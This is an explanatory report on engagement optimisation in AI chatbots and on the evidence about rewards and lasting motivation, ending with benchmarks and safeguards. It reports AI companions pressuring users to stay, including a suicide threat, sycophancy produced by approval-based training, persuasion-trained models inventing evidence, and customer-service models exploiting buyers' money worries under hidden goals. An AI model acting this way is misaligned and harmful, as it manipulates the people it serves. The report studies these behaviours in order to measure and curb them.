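About a year later, 439 of the original 1,182 users responded to a follow-up survey. According to *Living with AI Companions*, how much people had used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being at the end, but the two were linked indirectly. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, heavy users at the end of the year saw fewer people in person, and those who saw fewer people were less happy. Because the second survey measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being at the same time, it can't show whether using chatbots reduced people's contact with others or having less contact led them to use chatbots.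 The nearly two-thirds who didn't respond may also have fared differently.

Some users believe they are addicted to chatbots. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments and found three patterns, centred on role-play, companionship and endless questions and answers. Users described conflicts with the rest of their lives and relapses after they tried to stop. The common attraction was getting exactly what they wanted with almost no effort. Because the researchers searched for posts about addiction, their findings can show what the problem is like but not how common it is. A review of 12 studies, described by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, concludes that the evidence does not yet establish a distinct behavioural addiction. As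 with social media, users can try to stop and fail whether or not their behaviour is classed as an addiction.

Leaving can also be hard because the companion pressures the user to stay. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions while aged 18 to 25, 13 of whom shared extracts from their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes sent them unwanted sexual messages. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The study can't show how often this happens, because it had few participants and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their experiences. But it shows that the tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' short chats also occur in long relationships, in harsher forms.

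### How much of this comes from optimisation

None of these trials compared a chatbot trained to increase engagement with the same chatbot trained without that aim. How much harm engagement optimisation adds therefore has to be inferred, and the answer differs by type of harm.

Chatbots can reduce human contact, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, without being optimised for engagement. A chatbot that gave plain, correct answers and never tried to prolong a conversation would still replace the call to a relative about a recipe. Attachment to a warm chatbot doesn't require engagement optimisation either, since Kirk and colleagues produced the warmth by adjusting the model directly. Even a charity that built a kind companion could expect some users to miss it.

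Optimisation could still determine how much warmth people get. In the trial, both engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate setting, about 0.5, because the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of about 0.3, and models have been getting warmer each year. A developer who tuned only for engagement would therefore end up near the setting that creates the most attachment, without intending to. Testing with single conversations makes this worse, because it captures the 11-point advantage in the first session but misses its fall to 4 points by the twentieth.

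Sycophancy is more closely linked to optimisation because people preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the alternatives, so training on users' approval will tend to select for sycophancy. Its effect on social satisfaction appeared with tone held constant, so warmth doesn't explain the effect.

Manipulative goodbyes seem to be the clearest case of engagement-seeking, since they do little for a user except delay her. Flourish didn't use them, which shows that a companion app can do without them. But Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose, characters and business, and a language model asked to play a jealous lover might protest at a goodbye because lovers in novels do. Different measures of engagement can also have opposite effects. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too often when its developers trained it on users' heart reactions. Some wording, however, is chosen by the company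 rather than learned in training. Shen and colleagues quote a fixed notice that Character.AI displayed to people deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared".

The averages in these trials also don't show what happens to the most vulnerable users. Suppose a chatbot lowers the mental health of 2 per cent of its users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Their finding of no harm on average is therefore compatible with serious harm to tens of thousands of people on a service with millions of users. Kirk and colleagues point to lawsuits over the deaths of young users, but they monitored the participants in their trial throughout to keep them safe.

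The claim-checking assistant could learn the same habits even though its purpose is good. When a user says she is going to bed, it could reply that there is something she should know about a post she shared that afternoon. She would probably stay for another check out of curiosity, and the assistant's training reward would rise by 1 whether or not she was glad she stayed.

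## Can rewards build lasting motivation for good ends?

The claim-checking assistant is rewarded in training when a user checks another claim, but its defenders hope she will keep checking after the praise and badges stop, and will come to care whether what she shares is true. Psychologists and economists have tested for similar effects for half a century, mostly with certificates, cash and vouchers rather than AI.

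The learning rule for prediction error suggests that a reward's effect will fade after the rewards stop. After ten rewards of 1, the expected reward V was about 0.89. If the rewards then stop, each omission removes a fifth of what is left, so after ten omissions V is about 0.1. On this account, a person's motivation gradually returns to where it started, but some experiments suggest that it can end up lower. When people expect a reward for something they already like doing, they can become less interested in it once the reward stops, which economists call crowding out.

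### Crowding out

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, picked 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens out again during ordinary playtime and offered no certificate. Children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those given the surprise certificate.

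Lepper and colleagues thought that the children had come to see the certificate as their reason for drawing. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan offered another explanation, that people lose interest when a reward makes them feel controlled. A user who chose to turn on the assistant's rewards has little reason to feel controlled, but she might still conclude that she checks claims to earn the badges.

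Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies, most of which measured whether people chose to continue an activity after the rewards had ended. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, repeated the exercise with 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The two reviews agree closely, though they presumably share many experiments. The effects on what people chose to do, in standard deviations, were:

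| Reward | 1999 review | 2023 review |
|---|---|---|
| For doing the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For finishing it | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 |

A fall of 0.4 would take a typical person from the 50th to about the 34th percentile of interest. A badge for every check is a reward for finishing a task, so it is one of the riskier kinds, while sincere praise for a good check seems safer. Lehtivuori found no significant harm from unexpected rewards, but this may not apply to an assistant that regularly surprises its users, because after a month of surprise badges a user expects some to come, even if she can't tell when.

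The harm was much weaker when researchers asked people how interesting they found the task. On that measure, Lehtivuori found that rewards for doing well slightly increased interest. He also reviewed 42 samples of people at work and found almost no overall relationship between performance-related pay and interest in the job. Those were surveys rather than experiments, but they are a reason for caution about applying laboratory results directly to ordinary life.

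A group led by the psychologist Judy Cameron disputed the more pessimistic view of rewards. *The role of rewards in motivation* (Bardach and Murayama, 2025) reports that the group's 2001 analysis found that rewards tied to how well people performed either increased motivation or left it unchanged. The group also found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that the new analysis seemed to repeat the errors of Cameron's earlier ones. But both sides agreed that praise usually helps motivation, and that promising a prize just for taking part in an interesting activity tends to harm it. Badges for checking claims are therefore less risky for users who find the work tedious, since they have little interest to lose, than for enthusiasts, who might be better off without them.

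The size of the loss also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a user checks two doubtful claims a week unprompted, and rewards raise that to four for ten weeks, a gain of 20 checks. If she then checks only 1.5 a week, the loss cancels the gain after 40 weeks. If her interest recovers within a month, she loses only two checks. Bardach and Murayama cite experiments by Goswami and Urminsky in which temporary rewards had a strongly positive net effect, so measuring just after the rewards stop may exaggerate the damage.

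Bardach and Murayama also offer the best theoretical case for rewards, suggesting that a reward can be an "entry point" to an activity that later becomes rewarding in itself. A pupil who begins reading about Rome for a sticker learns enough to notice what she doesn't know, to see why the subject matters and to find the next book easier. The stickers should then stop, because they may distract her from her curiosity. Bardach and Murayama acknowledge that there is little evidence for this yet, and warn that short, self-contained trivia questions may not start the process, because the answer leaves nothing to explore. Checking whether a photograph is fake may be such a task.

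### Rewards for accuracy

The experiment closest to the claim-checking assistant comes from Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*. They showed 601 people 80 news headlines in a simulated Facebook format and asked whether they would share each one. One group won five points, which counted towards a lottery, for each true headline they shared and each false one they passed over. A second group won points for the reverse, and a third received no points. Everyone then saw 16 new headlines with no points on offer:

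| Earlier rewards | True headlines shared | False headlines shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% |
| For accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| For misinformation | 54% | 33% |

Ceylan and colleagues conclude that rewards can build a habit of sharing accurate news. The effect outlasted the rewards, but only for 16 headlines in the same session. People rewarded for accuracy also shared as many false headlines as unrewarded people. Their overall record improved because they shared more true ones. That could still help a platform, but it is an odd result for a method meant to stop misinformation.

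The points also showed people which headlines were true, whereas the unrewarded group received no feedback. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to recognise reliable headlines. Including a group that received the same information without points would have separated the effect of this learning from the effect of the reward.

The rewards did not change what people said they wanted. On a seven-point scale, people rated the importance of sharing accurate information at 6.6 after accuracy training and 6.5 without it. Ceylan and colleagues see this as a sign of habit, which can guide behaviour without a supporting goal. But the scores were so close to the maximum that the scale had almost no room to show an increase.

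In *Report #12* (2025), Clearer Thinking's Transparent Replications found serious statistical and reporting problems in another of the paper's four experiments, and fewer, smaller ones in this experiment. One of these smaller problems was the claim that the training worked equally well for habitual and occasional sharers, which was based on not finding a difference between them. Ceylan and colleagues reject most of the criticism and say they have replicated their findings about habit many times.

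An app that awards points for accuracy needs someone to decide what is true. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread*, left that decision to other users by adding "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated platform. Across six experiments with 951 people, the buttons signalled accuracy better than likes did, though imperfectly. People pressed "trust" on true posts 10 percentage points more often than on false ones, compared with a 6-point gap for "like".

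Other participants then chose which posts to share and saw how many people had trusted or distrusted each one they shared. They shared true posts at a rate 18 percentage points higher than false ones, compared with a gap of about 8 points for people who saw likes or dislikes, or no reactions. They didn't share less overall, so a platform could adopt the buttons without an obvious loss of engagement. But the buttons stayed in place throughout, so the experiments don't show what people would do after the buttons were removed. The participants who supplied the reactions also had no followers to please or opponents to punish. On a real platform, partisans might learn to press "distrust" on any post that hurts their side.

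Better sharing did not always come with more accurate beliefs. Globig and colleagues asked participants to rate the accuracy of posts from 0 to 100, then measured how far each rating was from the truth. The trust and distrust buttons reduced the average error in three of four experiments. In the first of these three, the average error was 47 points with trust or distrust reactions and 51 with likes or dislikes. Someone who rated every post at 50 would have an average error of 50.

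Money has a similar, modest effect. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) offered Americans up to $1 for correctly judging whether 16 political headlines were true. In the first of four experiments, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0. It also cut partisan bias, the tendency to believe headlines that suit one's own party, by 31 per cent. People mainly became more willing to believe true news that favoured the other side, and did not become significantly better at rejecting false news.

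Such a quick change suggests that some people already knew enough to answer correctly but needed a reason to use that knowledge. They may instead have reported what they thought a fact-checker would say. To test this, Rathje and colleagues promised another group feedback instead of money and gave them a short text about how much people value accuracy. Belief in true news from the other side rose from 35 to 44 per cent, compared with 49 per cent among paid participants. Appealing to a value people already held thus had about 60 per cent of the effect of payment.

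Rewards for accuracy also compete with other rewards. When Rathje and colleagues paid people to predict which headlines their own party would like, and then paid them to be accurate as well, they did no better at telling true from false than people who were not paid. They also became more inclined to share news that suited their side. The payments had little effect on the quality of what people said they would share, with a small improvement in the first experiment and none in the next two. An assistant inside a social media app would face the same competition from likes.

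Payment helps least when people have no relevant knowledge to draw on, because it cannot supply the missing evidence. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* used findings from academic journals that few participants would have known, with half of the findings reversed. Some participants received ten cents for each correct judgement, but payment did little to narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. The claim-checking assistant has an advantage in such cases because it rewards people for opening another source rather than for guessing.

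### Rewards for creative work

Much of the case against rewarding creativity comes from the psychologist Teresa Amabile. In *Motivation and Creativity* (1985), she asked young creative writers to write two short poems. Before the second, some ranked reasons for writing such as money and recognition, while others ranked reasons such as enjoying the play of words. Poets who didn't know which group was which judged the second poems by those who had ranked money and recognition to be less creative. Thinking about rewards for a few minutes was apparently enough to make the writers less creative, even without any actual reward.

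Amabile, Hennessey and Grossman (1986), in *Social Influences on Creativity*, let children use an instant camera and then had them tell a story. Children who had promised to tell the story in return for using the camera told less creative stories than children who saw the two as separate activities. Both groups used the camera, so making its use conditional on the story seems to have reduced creativity.

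Other researchers objected that people produce whatever is rewarded. In *Does Reward Increase or Decrease Creativity?*, Eisenberger and Selbst (1994) gave schoolchildren small rewards for inventive answers to a word task, and the children's drawings in a later task became more original. Rewarding undemanding answers made the drawings less original. This is one of the few experiments in which rewarding one kind of good work improved another, though both tasks took place within a short period.

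In *Rewards and Creative Performance*, Byron and Khazanchi (2012) reconciled many of these results by combining 60 studies. Rewards given specifically for being creative tended to improve creative work, especially when people also received useful feedback and had some choice. Rewards for just finishing a task, or for performing well in general, tended to make creative work slightly worse. In *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while interest in the task better predicted the quality of their work.

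An assistant for poets would therefore need to recognise when a poem is creative. Praising a user each time she finished a poem might well lead her to write more, but that kind of reward slightly harms creative work. Morgan and Ackerman suspect that praise is riskiest in creative work, and they propose studies comparing how users fare when they write poetry or stories with AI and when they look up facts.

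### Rewards for giving

Blood donation is the classic test of whether rewards damage public spirit. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would discourage people who gave out of altruism. Mellström and Johannesson tested this in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008) by inviting 262 Swedish students to take the health examination needed to become donors. Among women, 52 per cent agreed without payment, but only 30 per cent did when offered about $7. When they could give the money to charity, 53 per cent agreed. Payment had no significant effect on men.

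That experiment involved students who were not yet donors, and larger trials with real donations had different results. In *Rewarding Volunteers*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2014) worked with the American Red Cross to offer gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 to some of nearly 100,000 past donors. People who received the offer were more likely to give blood, especially when the card was worth more. Some of the extra donations came from people who would otherwise have donated elsewhere or a little later. The researchers found no lasting increase or decrease in donations after the offer ended.

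*Blood Donations and Incentives* (Goette and Stutzer, 2020) tested a reward closer to a reward loop by offering Swiss donors a lottery ticket. Donations rose, mainly among those who had given less often. But *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) combined the few suitable studies then available and found no reliable effect of financial incentives on whether people gave.

These results are acceptable for a blood service, because blood donated for a gift card is as useful to a patient as any other, and the service can offer another card next year. Other civic goals can require a lasting change in behaviour. If an app rewards people for sending polite messages to political opponents, for example, the messages have little value unless people remain polite when the app isn't tracking them.

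### Prize draws for people with addictions

Contingency management, a treatment for addiction, provides the strongest evidence that rewards can change difficult behaviour. Patients give urine samples, usually two or three times a week, and receive a voucher or a chance to win a prize whenever a test finds no drugs.

The psychologist Nancy Petry developed the prize version, in which patients draw slips from a bowl. In a typical bowl of 500 slips, 250 say only "good job", 209 win a prize worth about $1, 40 win one worth $20 and a single slip wins one worth $100. An average draw therefore costs the clinic

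(209 × $1 + 40 × $20 + 1 × $100) / 500 ≈ $2.22

Patients earn more prize draws with each week of clean tests, and the number drops back after a missed or positive one. The rewards vary, as a slot machine's do, but patients stake nothing and can win only by abstaining, which is what they came to the clinic to do.

Petry and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Prize-Based Incentives on Outcomes in Stimulant Abusers*, tested prize draws with 415 patients at community clinics. Over 12 weeks, 19 per cent of those who could win prizes stayed off stimulants and alcohol throughout, compared with 5 per cent of those who received only the usual treatment. In another of Petry's trials, prizes and vouchers of known value worked about equally well. These results are therefore evidence that rewards work, but not that unpredictable rewards work better than predictable ones.

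The benefit of rewarding abstinence with prizes shrinks after the prizes stop. *Prize-Based Contingency Management for the Treatment of Substance Abusers* (Benishek et al., 2014) combined 19 studies. The effect on abstinence was 0.46 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.33 up to three months later. At six months it was −0.09, too close to zero to count as a benefit or a harm.

A later review, *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment* (Ginley and colleagues, 2021), is more encouraging. It included voucher programmes as well as prizes and counted only objective tests such as urine samples. Patients who had received rewards had 22 per cent higher odds of abstinence than patients given other treatments, typically about 24 weeks after the rewards ended. If 30 per cent of the comparison patients tested clean, about 34 per cent of the rewarded patients would. Even a temporary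 effect can be valuable, because months without drugs reduce the risk of overdose and give patients time to find work or repair a marriage.

Few well-meant reward loops share the conditions that make this treatment work. The patient usually wants to stop, the goal is clear, and a urine test is hard to cheat. The clinic gains nothing by having her draw slips for longer than she needs to. An app that rewards users for being well informed has no similarly reliable test of whether they are.

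### Gyms, courses and streaks

*Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes at once on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The programmes combined reminders, planning and small rewards in different ways. About 45 per cent of them significantly increased weekly visits, by 9 to 27 per cent. The most successful programme gave people points worth about nine cents for returning after a missed workout.

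After the four weeks, only 8 per cent of the programmes, or about four, still had a measurable effect. With 54 tests, one or two would probably have appeared to succeed by chance. Larger payments may do better. Bardach and Murayama cite an experiment by Acland and Levy in which students paid to exercise kept exercising more after the payments ended. But the gain was about one extra visit every four weeks, and most of it disappeared after the winter holiday.

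Points and badges have had mixed results in education. Sailer and Homner (2020), in *The Gamification of Learning*, found average benefits of 0.49 standard deviations for learning, 0.36 for motivation and 0.25 for behaviour. When they counted only the more rigorous studies, the benefit for learning was more stable than the other two. Hanus and Fox (2015), in *Assessing the Effects of Gamification in the Classroom*, compared two versions of a 16-week university course. Students in the version with badges and a leaderboard became less motivated and scored lower in the final exam. Bardach and Murayama point out that most studies compare a whole package of game elements with none, so they can't show whether any benefit came from the points or from the story and teammates.

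Until 2016, the code-sharing site GitHub showed on each programmer's profile how many days in a row they had contributed. It then removed the counter without warning. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2021), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, found that many programmers then abandoned long streaks and worked less at weekends. Days with exactly one contribution also became rarer, which suggests that people had made some contributions just to extend their streaks. These were skilled people doing work that many of them enjoyed, yet even after months of daily contributions, many did not keep up the routine without the counter. This is what one would expect from C. Thi Nguyen's account of value capture, although many of the programmers may have been glad to work less at weekends.

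### Changing beliefs by argument

AI can also give people reasons instead of rewards. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still that much lower two months later. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

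That follow-up was longer than in any of the experiments on rewarding accuracy, and the effect spread beyond the subject of the conversation. Later work by the same group tested what causes the effect. In *Just the Facts* (2025), the dialogues stopped working when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (2025), Boissin and colleagues found much the same effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The content of the arguments therefore seems to matter more than any special trust in machines.

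Argument can also mislead. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and participants preferred the version that promoted conspiracies, so a developer who selected for users' approval might choose the wrong version. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its power to promote conspiracies, which suggests that honest argument favours the truth to some extent.

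*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people, the methods that made AI systems more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate. Similarly, the prosecutors trained by Wei and colleagues began to invent evidence.

The dialogues also serve a different purpose from a reward loop. They reach people who agree to spend several minutes discussing their beliefs, usually for a research payment, and someone devoted to a conspiracy theory may never start such a conversation. A person who comes away with a more accurate belief about the moon landings may be no more likely to check the next claim she sees. The two methods could be combined, with a small reward for starting a conversation and evidence to persuade her once it begins, but the reward would then depend on her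 taking part and not on her changing her mind.

### Habits, skills and values

No published trial appears to have used AI to time rewards for truth-seeking, creativity or public spirit and then followed people after the rewards stopped. The nearest comparison is a medical trial, reported by Lauffenburger and colleagues (2024) in *The Impact of Using Reinforcement Learning to Personalize Communication on Medication Adherence*, which sent daily text messages to people with diabetes. A learning system chose the style of each message, including whether to offer encouragement, based on what had led that patient to take their pills. After adjustment for earlier habits, adherence was about 14 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. But the trial had only 60 patients and a wide margin of error, and it measured adherence while the messages were still arriving.

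A trial of the claim-checking assistant could answer the open questions. The developer would randomly assign users to receive rewards, the same information without rewards, or nothing, and would switch everything off after ten weeks. Six months later, researchers would test whether users still checked claims. If 20 per cent of the untreated users did so, and 23 per cent of the rewarded users, the trial would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot for a university laboratory but few for a popular app.

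The test should take place outside the app, because a person can learn to check claims only where a badge is offered. It should also include false claims that favour the user's own side. The assistant's rules give her the same reward for checking a claim she already distrusts as for checking one she wants to believe, so she can collect every badge without questioning her own views.

If a reward doesn't change someone's values, its usefulness depends on how much of the desired behaviour it can cover. A gym can count visits and a clinic can test urine, and in both cases the behaviour alone achieves most of the goal. An app can record only a small part of what someone reads, repeats to friends and decides not to look into. The rest depends on the person wanting to know the truth, and Ceylan and colleagues found no sign that rewards strengthen that wish.

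## Safeguards in training, testing and product design

A developer who builds the claim-checking assistant despite these doubts can still limit its harm. Much depends on the training reward, because rewarding the wrong measure can defeat other safeguards. For instance, when Williams and colleagues filtered false claims out of their booking assistant's training data, the assistant learned to talk customers out of the trip instead.

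### What companies say they optimise for

A few months after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI set out its aims for ChatGPT in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. But it does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

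Developers who ignore time spent remove one incentive to prolong conversations. Return visits are a better measure than minutes, but they have a similar flaw. A student who learns to write a good cover letter may stop asking for help, while one who never learns comes back for every application. Counting return visits therefore favours the assistant that taught nothing. Leaving the count out of the training reward does not help much if the company releases whichever version brings more people back, because that also optimises for return visits.

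OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that one section commits the company to optimising replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Excluding only non-beneficial time makes sense, because a user may spend an hour learning algebra or being flattered, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial.

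Anthropic's rules for Claude, published in January 2026, cover the model's conduct more than the company's measures. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but they accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not because we feel compelled to.

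This standard is close to Frankfurt's and has the same practical difficulty. Unless the user has said what she wants, the model has to guess what she would endorse. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not match the document. Neither company's rule comes with a figure that outsiders could check.

A company's business model affects how much such promises cost it. A subscriber pays the same fee whether she sends ten messages a day or a hundred, and the extra messages add to the company's computing costs. Advertising can bring in more revenue when people use the product for longer. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, while Anthropic said that it would keep Claude free of them. But subscriptions don't remove the conflict of interest, because a company also profits from a subscriber who feels unable to leave.

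### Rewarding what lasts

A developer could instead train the assistant on whether it helped people in the long run. Suppose it surveys 1,000 users after six months, and half of them have benefited. If 60 per cent of those who benefited reply, but only 20 per cent of the others, the developer receives 300 good reports and 100 bad ones, so the assistant appears to have helped 75 per cent of its users. The developer also can't easily tell which of several hundred messages made the difference. A reward that covers six months also increases the reward the system can earn by changing what users want, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

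Testing what people can do alone avoids some of these problems. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants learned data science. Those with an AI assistant performed better on the tasks, but were less able to answer technical questions about their new skills and more confident in what AI could do. Judging them by their work with the assistant would have overstated what they had learned.

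The claim-checking assistant could use a similar test. It would offer no praise or badges on one randomly chosen day each week, and its training reward would count only the checks a user made that day. If badges made the user check more on other days but lose interest without them, the assistant's score would fall. The user might still postpone checks until the badges returned, so the developer would have to compare whole weeks as well.

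Chalkidis and Søgaard also suggest making the encouragement of critical thinking a separate part of the reward used to train AI systems. In a small demonstration, they told the DeepSeek V3.2 model to ask questions that would make users reflect, instead of giving long answers. When asked for a recipe, the model asked what the user wanted. They say that researchers still need to test the effects of adding this reward to training.

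Questions that encourage critical thinking are hard to score. If the score counted questions, a model could raise it by asking pointless ones. Even a good question prolongs the conversation, so a test for engagement-seeking might penalise the same reply that a test for critical thinking rewards. Some users may also just want an answer, such as a parent who needs a recipe for hungry children.

### Scoring engagement hooks

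A developer needs to check what a system has learned, whatever the training reward. Since the faulty GPT-4o update, OpenAI has added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

Outside researchers have built public tests, such as *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Its 660 prompts, written with help from language models, are meant to draw out six kinds of "dark pattern", a term for designs that steer people against their own intentions. One category, user retention, covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. Three language models judged the replies of 14 chatbots and identified this behaviour in 77 per cent of replies on average, ranging from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B.

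These figures don't show how often the chatbots behaved this way in ordinary use, because Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke it. The models are also old now. A friendly tone is different from an attempt to keep someone talking, though the category name might suggest the latter.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a code of conduct for chatbots with advice from psychologists and safety staff at AI companies. They then searched 3.2 million real conversations for messages that had led ChatGPT to break the code. The resulting test has 969 opening messages, 322 of them real and 647 rewritten from real ones. Each message comes with the rules it might lead a chatbot to break, making 3,147 checks in all. A chatbot's score is the percentage of checks it fails.

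One rule forbids engagement hooks, meaning tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. Examples include cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and warmth that exceeds the request. Other rules cover flattery, claims to have emotions and failing to admit to being an AI. Four models released in September 2026 had these overall failure rates:

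| Model | Opening messages | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |

Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, failed 67.3 per cent of the checks on opening messages. The large improvement since then suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour when they try. Greater capability alone doesn't explain the improvement, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 outperform Grok 4.7 on general tests. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason also made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues had published the opening messages before these four models came out, but kept the longer conversations secret. The four models ranked in the same order on both, so the newer models' low failure rates probably don't come from training on the published test.

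The results for engagement hooks alone are less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, found hooks in 49 per cent of the replies it checked, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79 per cent of the same replies. Human annotators agreed with Claude's verdicts about 83 per cent of the time and with GPT-5.4's about 58 per cent. Slight changes to the wording of a user's message reversed the verdict in 14 of 36 comparisons. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though the gap between the best and worst on this rule exceeded 50 percentage points.

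The rule also treats very different replies alike, counting both "Feel free to reach out anytime" and a complaint that the user has stayed away too long as hooks. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, promising one more thing kept people in the conversation far longer than other tactics did. A developer who wanted to protect users would fix such promises before polite farewells, even if both lowered the score equally.

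### Detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users

A model can pass such tests and still behave badly once a business gives it a goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants. In one scenario, an airline passenger who is very short of money must choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it used the passenger's money worries as a reason to take the voucher.

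The researchers first recorded which of two options each model preferred, then told it to promote the other. To find out whether it exploited a weakness, they varied one sentence in the customer's message, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now". They then measured how often the reply used that sentence to pressure the customer:

targeting = (rise among vulnerable customers) − (rise among other customers)

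Targeting is the difference between two rises, each measured as the change when the model receives a goal. If the goal raised the rate from 2 to 20 per cent for customers short of money and from 2 to 10 per cent for the others, targeting would be 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. Across nine open models, targeting was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the goal, and 12 targeted distress or money worries. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted the goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. GPT-5.4 mini sometimes promoted the goal but was less likely to use money worries against customers who had them.

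Jiang and colleagues also trained small language models to distinguish exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk. The best model was right 79 per cent of the time when it read only the reply, and 83 per cent when it also read the customer's message. General-purpose chatbots averaged at most 62 per cent on the same task, where guessing would give 50.

A detector with this accuracy is more useful for finding cases to review than for proving wrongdoing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sales pitches are exploitative, and the detector correctly classifies 83 per cent of each kind. It catches 83 exploitative pitches but also flags 153 ordinary ones, so about two-thirds of the pitches it flags are ordinary. It also does worse on weaknesses absent from its training data, and an adaptive assistant may find weaknesses that nobody has listed.

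Finding out who is responsible is harder still. When the instructions told the model to hide its goal, the detectors could barely tell whether a pitch came from the business's instructions or from the model's own preference. Two human annotators who judged 50 such replies were right 56 and 66 per cent of the time. Training the detectors on examples of hidden goals helped considerably. As a simpler remedy, Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require businesses to register the goals they give their assistants. An auditor could then look up the goal, provided the business had registered it honestly.

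### What short conversations leave out

The customer service test covered single replies in invented situations and didn't measure whether customers followed the advice. The longer conversations in *EUDAIMONIA* had two to five turns. ChatGPT wrote all the earlier replies in them, so the test shows how a model responds to an existing conversation but not how it would have guided one itself.

A chatbot's following a rule in its first reply offers limited reassurance about later ones. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues continued 270 conversations with a simulated user. When the first reply had followed a rule, the chatbot broke that rule within the next three exchanges 46 per cent of the time. Even these longer tests would miss changes that develop over weeks, such as the growing sadness at parting that Kirk and colleagues found in their month-long trial.

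Some harmful design choices don't show up in what a chatbot says. The code behind *EUDAIMONIA* also tells developers not to rely on excessive notifications or intermittent rewards to bring people back, and to support users who want to limit their time. The benchmark doesn't test these rules because they concern the whole product. The claim-checking assistant could break all of these rules through the timing of its messages, even if every message were polite.

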